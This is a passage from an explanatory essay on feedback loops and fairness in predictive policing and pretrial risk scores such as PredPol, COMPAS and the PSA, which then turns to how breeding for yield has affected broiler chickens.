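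The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate, at 18%, and the lowest reporting rate, at 13%. The model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots there as the district actually had. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it predicted 126.1% as many. Predictions like these would send Usaquén fewer patrols than its crime justified and Kennedy more. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy before the model would select it.

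Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth, but the model still often chose the wrong squares, because a district average doesn't show which streets have the unreported crime. A simple moving average of past crime made similar errors, so the aftershock formula did not cause them. The error may not always fall on the same groups. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations.

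In most cities, predictive policing software replaces an older method of hot spot policing, in which analysts map recent crimes and send patrols to the densest clusters. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Baltimore by simulating 300 days of patrols from January 2019, using the city's crime records. It tested PredPol against two hot spot methods, one using the past month of crimes and the other using at least a year. The eight scenarios varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

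PredPol detected the largest proportion of crime in seven of the eight scenarios. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in average police share in five scenarios, and in police relative to crime in six. The long-memory hot spot method usually had the largest gap. On average, ordinary hot spot policing was therefore less fair than PredPol, which has attracted most of the criticism.

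PredPol's advantage may not last. Its patrols became less evenly matched to neighbourhoods' crime in all eight scenarios, while the long-memory method's did so in only three. PredPol also amplified bias fastest on most measures, although the short-memory hot spot method usually amplified the racial gap in police share faster. The results cover only 300 days, so it is unknown whether the ranking would have reversed later.

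The direction of the bias varied too. When the simulation used only aggravated assaults, the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were nearly all Black, apart from Downtown. When it used all crime records, most were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. A neighbourhood counts as over-policed if its share of officers exceeds its share of recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treat the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so if past policing inflated the figures for Black neighbourhoods, their measure would not detect that. They also assume that every neighbourhood has the same reporting rate, so the simulation cannot show the problem found in Bogotá, and that patrols deter no crime.

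### Evidence from real patrols

The most rigorous field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day a crime analyst and the PredPol algorithm each prepared a map of 20 squares, and a random draw decided which map officers received. The officers did not know which one they had. Mohler and colleagues report that in accuracy tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, the algorithm's squares contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts'.

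The effect on crime is less certain. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, describes the 7.4% fall as a statistically significant improvement over the analysts. But Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler write in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, so they had no obvious reason to understate its success.

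Their 2018 paper compares arrests under the two kinds of map. Across the divisions as a whole, arrests did not rise on the algorithm's days, and the racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly. Inside the marked squares, arrests roughly doubled.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' squares | Arrests in algorithm's squares | Black share, analysts | Black share, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
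| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

*Brantingham and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood to allow for unequal numbers of days.*

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the extra crime in the algorithm's squares. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both maps in two divisions, and lower under the algorithm's map in Foothill. The results are good evidence against a dramatic racial effect but weak evidence against a moderate one, because the numbers are small. In Southwest, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the Black share runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

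The trial also had no data on stops or searches that ended without an arrest, and it could not show whether the arrests under either map were fair. Nor could comparing the two maps reveal a feedback loop that built up over several months. The maps alternated at random within the same neighbourhoods, so patrols of both types contributed to the same crime records, and a loop would have affected the analyst's map as well as the algorithm's. A police chief who already uses hot spot maps can learn from the trial that switching to PredPol probably won't change who gets arrested very much, but not whether she should use hot spot maps at all.

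Police can concentrate patrols without making many arrests. Akpinar and colleagues summarise a randomised experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), in which serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. Officers made four arrests in 20,000 patrols, which is far too few to sustain a feedback loop through arrest data. Another trial, in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant fall in crime.

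The Markup analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol's software made in routine use for 38 American police forces between 2018 and 2021. The company had left the data on an unsecured server. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. They had a higher proportion of White residents in only eight. In one part of Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, the software predicted crimes 12,187 times in nearly two years. The company said that Jacksonville's police had set up too many daily shifts.

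These figures show whom the software targeted, but not whether it targeted them too much, because the same neighbourhoods may also have had more burglaries. The Markup also could not measure a feedback loop, since almost no police force would disclose how officers had responded to the predictions. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrests in the marked areas were no more frequent on days with a prediction than on days without one, possibly because officers ignored the maps.

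PredPol's defenders see the extra patrols as a service to residents. A 2018 study led by one of its founders estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. The researchers found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the algorithm less accurate. According to The Markup, the company declined to adopt the change because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods".

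Whether a patrol protects people depends on what officers do when they arrive. The Markup cites research finding that New York's Operation Impact, which sent large numbers of police into certain areas, lowered the school performance of Black boys who lived there. Another study found that the more often police stopped boys, the more delinquent behaviour the boys reported 6, 12 and 18 months later. If the stops caused the behaviour, patrols could increase delinquency itself as well as the amount that gets recorded, and filtering the records would not prevent that increase.

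Patrols also need reasonably accurate predictions to protect anyone. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) checked 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime. Police had not patrolled the locations analysed, so deterrence does not explain the misses. Any forecast for one block and one shift will usually be wrong, and a fair test would compare the software with an analyst, as the Los Angeles trial did. But a success rate below 0.5% gives an officer very little reason to treat a person in a marked square as a suspect.

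### What police use in 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors, took over parts of the business. Predictive policing has continued since the closure. Baltimore's police began using predictive models around 2018, and Semsar and colleagues advise the city to simulate any such system on local data before officers rely on it.

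In Britain, Amnesty International reported in *Automated Racism* (February 2025) that at least 32 police forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used tools that assess individuals. Amnesty argued that the data reflect years of heavier policing of Black people and poor areas, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the places with the most reported crime, and that visible patrols in hot spots deter violence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife crime model at West Midlands Police among deployed systems, and warns of feedback loops and an uneven rise in stop and search.

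The police chiefs' reply is reasonable for a tool that uses only residents' reports, although such a tool can still make the kind of error found in Bogotá. The reply does not apply to a tool that also uses records of arrests or of stop and search, because officers generate those records. A force could settle much of the argument by publishing what share of its model's data comes from each source.

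Some American agencies make predictions about people instead of places. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, sent deputies more than 12,500 times to check on people it expected to offend, and at least one in ten people on its list were minors. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country. Cameras read number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents may then alert local police, who pull the driver over for something minor, such as speeding or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. The Border Patrol's parent agency said that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under strict policies and constitutional protections.

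Burglary victims will call the police whether or not the software marked their street, but nobody reports contraband in a car that officers let pass. Officers find it only in the cars they stop, so the results of these stops are discovered incidents. If the agency uses them to decide which journeys look suspicious, it is in the same position as the officer in the urn model who has no reported incidents. Nearly all its evidence will come from drivers on routes it already distrusts, with none from smugglers on other roads.

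## Do risk scores make bail and sentencing less just?

After an arrest, an American court must decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts now give the judge a *risk score*, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to be rearrested or to miss court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of Americans live in places that use such tools. Judges in some states also see scores when they pass sentence. Supporters hope that better predictions will let courts jail fewer people without an increase in crime. Critics fear that past discrimination affects the scores and so leads to more jail for the people who suffered it. Field studies have mostly found smaller effects than either side expected.

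### How the tools produce a score

The best-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, now called Equivant. According to ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, it uses the answers to 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The factors include education and employment as well as past offences. The software gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, of a violent offence and of missing court. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high. The main score estimates the risk of a new misdemeanour or felony within two years.

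Northpointe keeps the exact COMPAS calculation secret, but it is probably simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that researchers who tried to reconstruct the calculation found something close to a weighted sum. *Algorithms and Recidivism* (Scaria, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a formula using only age and number of previous convictions performed as well as COMPAS.

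The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is more open. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development. Its nine inputs cover the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or gender. Its designers appear to have used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the results to whole points. If a past missed hearing multiplied the odds of another by 2.1, for example, it would count for two points. The PSA scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own policies and resources, converts these into a recommendation, such as release without payment or cash bail. Cash bail is a sum that defendants must deposit with the court before they can go home.

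Researchers often measure accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. One review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools ranked such pairs in the wrong order roughly three times in ten.

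COMPAS did much worse at predicting violence. In Broward County, Florida, only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. It also overestimated women's risk. Among people with high scores for general reoffending, 47.5% of women reoffended, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

People are not obviously better than risk scores at predicting reoffending. In the experiment with the two-input formula, untrained volunteers who read a short description of each defendant did about as well as COMPAS. But the volunteers learned after every guess whether they had been right, which no judge does. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that volunteers did considerably worse in studies without this feedback.

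### Rearrest is a poor measure of crime

Nobody has a complete record of the crimes defendants commit, so researchers build and test risk scores with data on arrests or convictions. Rearrest is a proxy for reoffending, and it depends on the police as well as the defendant.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit another offence. Police arrest three-quarters of the offenders in the first group and half of those in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first group's streets more. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the first group as more dangerous, and an auditor who compared its predictions with arrest records would find no mistakes. Yet among the people who were not rearrested, a quarter of those in the second group had committed another offence, compared with a seventh of those in the first.

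As in predictive policing, the error is probably larger for drug possession than for crimes that victims report. Broad definitions of reoffending include many minor offences, and ProPublica's count included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence.

Criminal history is also one of the main inputs to risk scores. A person from a heavily policed area may have more past arrests, which raise her score, and a higher chance of another arrest, which makes the score look accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend putting more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, because courts record these regardless of how many officers are on patrol. But the records may not show whether a defendant fled or missed the bus.

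### The dispute over COMPAS

*Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and Black, had tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, and had a record of juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and White, had shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. He got a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing thousands of dollars' worth of electronics.

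Any tool with an AUC below 0.7 will produce some pairs like this, so the important evidence was statistical. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests over the next two years. They counted both medium and high scores as "higher risk".

| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
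|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rearrested, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| Higher-risk score, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the last two rows. The third row gives the *false positive rate*, the share of people who were labelled high risk among those who did not reoffend. It was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often labelled low risk. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the false positive rate was about three times as high for Black defendants.

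Northpointe replied by citing the figures in the second row. Defendants with a higher-risk score had about the same chance of rearrest whatever their race, so a judge had no reason to interpret the score differently for Black and White defendants. Other critics of ProPublica showed that COMPAS was also *calibrated*, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates.

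ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than White defendants of the same age and gender with similar criminal records and the same later outcome. This does not prove that COMPAS counted race itself as a risk factor, because the comparison did not include education or employment. COMPAS considers both, and they may differ between the groups because of earlier discrimination.

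According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica's two-year dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The figures in the first two rows of the table are therefore too high. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates in the last two rows, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the two standards conflict

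Northpointe and ProPublica were both right about their own statistic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a tool usually cannot meet both standards when the groups have different *base rates*. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. She starts from an equation that holds for any tool with a high-risk cut-off:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

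Here p is the base rate and FPR is the false positive rate. PPV is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 50% of group A and 30% of group B reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool labels high risk reoffend, and the tool misses 40% of reoffenders.

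| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Others labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

A designer can equalise the false positive rates, but the groups will then differ on another measure. If the tool wrongly labelled 40% of group B's non-reoffenders high-risk, as it does in group A, it would mislabel 280 of them instead of 120. A high-risk label would then be correct 60% of the time in group A but only 39% in group B. Alternatively, the designer could raise the cut-off for group A until its false positive rate fell to 17%. If 60% of that group's high-risk labels were still correct, the tool would miss 74% of its reoffenders, against 40% of group B's.

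Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result at about the same time for scores without a cut-off. If a score is calibrated for both groups, the average score for reoffenders and the average score for non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

The equation also shows that most of the gap in Broward County came from base rates. If Black defendants had been rearrested at the White rate, with the other two quantities unchanged, their false positive rate would have been 27% instead of 45%, and the White rate was 23%. Any tool with similar accuracy would therefore have produced most of the disparity, however carefully it was designed.

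COMPAS may still be unjust. The base rates are rates of rearrest, and the equation does not show how much of the difference between them comes from behaviour and how much from policing. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders, the higher base rate for Black defendants is partly a product of discrimination, and COMPAS labels more of them high-risk as a result.

The consequences depend on what a court does with a label. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone labelled high risk a longer penalty. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, these people spend an average of 12 extra days there in group A and about 5 in group B. If the label instead brings drug treatment or help with finding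 work, the same errors benefit group A more.

Researchers have relied on the Broward data so often that the literature can look stronger than it is. In *Efficiency vs. Equity*, Atkinson and Casagrande (2026) reviewed 56 studies, 79% of which concluded that AI can or does contribute to bias in risk assessment. They warn that this result depends heavily on a few real-world datasets, especially the one from Broward County.

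### What better predictions could achieve

Human decisions may be worse than the scores. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and four colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York and compared it with the city's judges. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. They seemed to put too much weight on the current charge. They often released high-risk defendants with minor charges and jailed low-risk defendants with serious ones. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the riskiest.

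The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the model had made the decisions. Crime, which here mainly meant missing court, could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the number of people in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% without any change in crime. The model could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

These projections face the *selective labels problem*. A researcher can see whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed one would have. A jailed defendant might have behaved differently from a released one with the same record, because the judge may have noticed something that is not in the data. Suppose 20% of released defendants with a certain record miss court, and judges jailed the others with that record for talking about leaving the state. If released, 40% of the jailed group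 might have missed court, and a simulation that assumed 20% would exaggerate the benefits of release.

The New York researchers reduced this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so both kinds of judge saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge released 90% of defendants and a strict judge released 70%, the lenient judge's cases included some people whom the strict judge would have jailed, and the researchers could see how they behaved after release. The researchers had no such comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tried a range of assumptions about how risky these people were.

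The simulation is good evidence that judges make avoidable mistakes, but weaker evidence that a risk score in court would correct them. Its model was more sophisticated than COMPAS or the PSA and made every decision, whereas real scores only advise a judge. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic errors. Replacing judges only in the cases where they made such errors improved decisions, but the benefit of replacing them in every case depended on how one weighs jail against crime.

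### What happened when courts used scores

In Kentucky, a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed their bail decisions markedly, but the number of defendants released rose only a little. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits. Racial disparities in detention did not change once she accounted for differing regional trends.

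Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that if judges had always followed it, sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is less certain than the New York estimate because it assumes that prisoners would have behaved like released people with the same score. Judges often departed from the recommendations, and the score influenced them less over time.

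Results from other places look more encouraging. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 studies and found that risk assessment was associated with 37% lower odds of incarceration and 15% lower odds of reoffending. If the odds of incarceration fell by 37%, a court that jailed 40% of defendants would jail about 30%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but they too reported a shortage of good studies.

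Courts rarely introduce a risk score on its own, so its effects are hard to isolate. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the PSA in 2014. A study of more than 60,000 people by the research organisation MDRC then found less use of cash bail, more releases, and no increase in new crime or missed hearings, according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*. The county had changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the PSA may explain only part of these results. New Jersey also made risk assessment part of a wider move away from cash bail in 2017. Pretrial detention there then fell by 67%, according to Liu and colleagues, who warn that such successes are hard to separate from broader reforms.

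These cases do show that a government can use risk scores and still jail far fewer people. A government that wants to release more people can use a score to choose them and to reassure the public, though it could release many of them without one.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA in the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings. From 2017 to 2019, a random draw decided whether the court official at each hearing could see the PSA and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of the cases.

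The PSA had some influence on who got cash bail but almost none on how many people did. Officials made the decision it recommended in 75.5% of cases when they had the tool, and the decision it would have recommended in 69.9% of cases when they didn't. When they disagreed with the tool, they were usually more lenient. In the hearings without the PSA, the tool would have recommended cash bail for 36.5% of defendants, and officials imposed cash bail on 25.2%. With the PSA, they imposed it on 25.6%.

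To judge whether decisions improved, the researchers had to compare mistakes they could only partly observe. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it, which nobody can observe directly. Randomisation gets round this because the share of defendants who would behave well if released without bail is the same in both halves of the trial, apart from chance. Each of these defendants either got that release or got unnecessary bail. So if the PSA raises the share who get release and behave well from 55% to 57%, it must have reduced unnecessary bail by two percentage points, even though the total share who would behave well remains unknown.

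The PSA made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This held for White and non-White defendants and for men and women. An earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), found hints that the PSA made officials more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but no substantial effect on racial differences.

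Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if officials had always followed the PSA's recommendations. They would have imposed unnecessary cash bail far more often than they did. When the outcome measured is new crime, the evidence favours the officials' actual decisions if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios, the evidence is inconclusive. In the New York simulation, by contrast, the algorithm did better than the judges, though the two studies tested different tools in different courts.

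The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers more cases and has a similar result. Officials did respond to high scores. Of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, officials released 45% without payment when they could see the score and 58% when they could not. But 28% of all defendants in the half with the PSA committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other half, and the difference was not significant. Days in jail, missed hearings and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

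Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, bail may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without payment but not if given cash bail. If the decision makes no difference to how the other 95% behave, even perfect predictions would not help much.

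The trial makes a large change in either direction unlikely in that county, but its null result doesn't prove that scores are harmless. The 1,891 cases were around 40% of the total, which suggests about 4,700 in the full trial. On a rough calculation, the one-point difference in new crime then has a margin of error of about two and a half points either way. The true effect could be anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5, and the uncertainty is larger for smaller groups such as non-White women.

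The trial also compared the PSA with the county's existing decisions, which may already have been unjust. If Black defendants were getting cash bail too often before the trial, a finding of no change means that they still were. Nor could the trial test for slow effects, because the same officials decided cases with and without the PSA, and anything they gradually learned from it would have affected both sets of cases. The result is best read as evidence against the claim that an advisory score transforms bail, for better or worse. It is little guide to COMPAS, sentencing, or systems in which officials have to follow the score.

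### Jail for what a person might do

Using a risk score could be unjust even if its error rates were equal across groups. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Risk-based pretrial detention is a form of what legal scholars call "precrime". The state locks people up to prevent future acts, before a court has convicted them of anything. This arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents who can still decide to obey the law. Narayanan does not endorse this argument, but objects that the debate about fairness between groups has pushed it aside.

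The objection takes the form of what Nozick calls a side constraint. On this view, the state may not jail someone to benefit others unless that person has done something to deserve it, however much crime the jailing would prevent. In the worked example above, 40% of the 800 people labelled high risk would not have reoffended, so if a court detained them all, 320 people would lose their freedom needlessly. Equalising error rates would only change how these losses are divided between the groups.

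Legal scholars also criticise risk scores for judging a defendant by what similar people have done, a complaint Scaria and colleagues found in 11 papers. A 60% risk score doesn't measure a defendant's guilt, and nothing she says at the hearing can change how others with her record behaved.

Defenders of scores answer that judges already make predictions. A judge who refuses bail because a defendant seems likely to flee is relying, as a score does, on experience with other people. If scores were banned, judges would still make these predictions, but without a record of how they made them. Liu and colleagues therefore say that scores should be compared with judges' own discretion, by asking whether decisions would be more or less biased without the tool.

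This answer works against anyone who would abolish scores and keep detention as it is. It has less force against someone who objects to all detention for predicted acts, because that person would object to a judge's hunch too. Few people want to abolish such detention altogether. Most would accept that a court may hold a defendant who has threatened to kill a witness, and the threat is something he did himself. A score based mainly on age and past arrests contains no such evidence. One could therefore accept detention in a few cases and still reject a score as sufficient grounds for it.

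Sentencing raises a different problem, because the court has already established guilt. One of the usual aims of sentencing is to give offenders what they deserve, and a risk score can conflict with that aim. Scaria and colleagues cite a study that found age to be the most important factor in COMPAS's violence scores, with young defendants scoring nearly twice as high as older ones. A judge who sentenced only to minimise reoffending would therefore give a 19-year-old a longer sentence than a 50-year-old for the same crime. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, since young people are less responsible for their actions.

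Risk scores might also entrench detention by making it look scientific. Narayanan lists this among the possible objections to risk prediction, since a technical improvement can take the place of deeper reform, but he admits that the effect is hard to test. In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessment after campaigners warned of inaccuracy and bias. The state therefore kept cash bail, which lets a rich defendant buy release while a poor defendant who poses less risk may stay in jail.

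The New York simulation showed that officials could use the same predictions either to empty jails or to reduce crime. Officials can also change what a tool is for, as American immigration authorities did. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment to advise its officers on whether to detain or release people facing deportation. In 2018 Reuters reported that the agency had removed "release" from the software's possible recommendations. Officers could still release someone, but the software would no longer suggest it, even for a low-risk person. In optimisation terms, the agency had removed one of the options, so the software recommended detention whatever its estimates of risk. An auditor who checked only whether those estimates were accurate, or equally accurate for every group, would not have noticed the change.

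## What has breeding and housing for yield done to farm animals?

Animal farming has a much longer record of optimisation than the courts do. Breeders have selected meat chickens, which the industry calls *broilers*, for fast growth since the 1940s, and farmers have built their barns and schedules around these birds. Animal Law Europe's *A Lifetime of Suffering*, a campaigning policy brief that uses United Nations figures, puts the number of chickens slaughtered worldwide at around 70 billion a year. *Managing health issues in broilers* (Muir, Groves and Reece, 2026) reports that more than 90% of chicken meat comes from specialised systems that keep birds on litter in barns and give them formulated feed. Most of this is *intensive farming*, which means keeping many animals in close confinement to lower the cost of each unit of food. At this scale, a problem that affects one bird in a hundred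 affects about 700 million birds a year.

### Three chickens on the same feed

In the 1940s the American supermarket chain A&P wanted a meatier chicken and proposed a national breeding contest, the Chicken of Tomorrow. The journalist McKenna writes in *Unbuilding the Chicken of Tomorrow* that the winner's birds weighed three to four pounds at twelve weeks. Today's American broilers average 6.6 pounds at 47 days.

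Feed, housing and medicine also improved over those decades, so this comparison does not show how much of the change is genetic. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta isolated the effect of genetics. The university keeps one strain of chicken that has not been selected for growth since 1957 and another that has not been since 1978. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each alongside 180 Ross 308 commercial broilers, as bred in 2005. All three strains lived in the same kind of pen and ate the same modern feed.

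| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Feed per kg of weight gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.85 kg |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 2.14 kg |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.92 kg |

The 2005 birds were 4.6 times as heavy as the 1957 birds and needed a third less feed per kilogram gained. (Some later papers, including *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, give the feed improvement as 50%, an arithmetical error based on the same figures.) Since the feed and pens were the same, the difference comes almost entirely from the birds' genes. The experiment does not show how each strain would do in a commercial barn, because the pens held at most about four birds per square metre and the researchers measured growth rather than welfare.

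### How a breeder ranks birds

Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding*, describe the modern method from the inside, since they work for Aviagen, which breeds the Ross 308. Staff measure every candidate on more than forty traits. For each trait, a statistical model combines the bird's own measurement with those of its relatives, and often with its DNA, to produce an *estimated breeding value*. This is a prediction of how far the bird's genes will move its offspring above or below the average. In its simplest form, the ranking is then a weighted sum,

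I = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each a is a breeding value and each w is the weight the company gives that trait. The top scorers become parents. It takes about four years for their genes to reach ordinary farms.

A trait that breeders give zero weight can still change, because many genes affect more than one trait. Geneticists measure this overlap with the *genetic correlation*. In Aviagen's data, this correlation is 0.24 between body weight and leg defects. So if a breeder selects only for body weight and raises it by one genetic standard deviation (a unit of the genetic spread within the flock), leg defects should rise by 0.24 of a standard deviation.

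Suppose the breeder selects just as hard but gives sound legs a weight of w and growth a weight of 1. If the genetic correlation between growth and leg defects is r, growth changes by (1 − rw)/√(1 + w² − 2rw) and leg defects by (r − w)/√(1 + w² − 2rw).

| Weight on sound legs | Gain in growth | Change in leg defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +0.24 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | +0.14 |
| 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.26 |
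| 1 | 0.62 | −0.62 |

*Changes are in genetic standard deviations.*

Leg health keeps declining unless breeders give it a weight of at least 0.24 when selecting birds, so a company can truthfully say that it selects for leg health while leg health declines. By the formula, preventing the decline reduces the gain in growth by only 3%. The real reduction is larger, because the formula assumes the breeder knows every bird's genetic value exactly, and leg health is harder to predict than body weight.

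*Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken* modelled breeding plans and found the same pattern. Selecting on an index of production traits alone gave the largest gains in production but weakened the birds' antibody response. Adding antibodies and feed intake to the index cut the gains in body weight by 6% to 25%.

Other species have had similar problems. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) write that livestock breeders neglected fertility, health and welfare while pursuing growth. But the decline is not inevitable. *Reproductive robustness differs between generalist and specialist maternal rabbit lines* cites high-producing rabbits and dairy cows that did not suffer these effects.

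### Legs and hearts

A broiler reaches its slaughter weight of about 2.3 kg at five weeks, but its skeleton does not mature until about 25 weeks. Its breast muscle is also disproportionately large, which moves its centre of gravity forward and puts more strain on its joints. A bird that finds walking hard sits more, so its bones and muscles get less of the exercise they need to develop.

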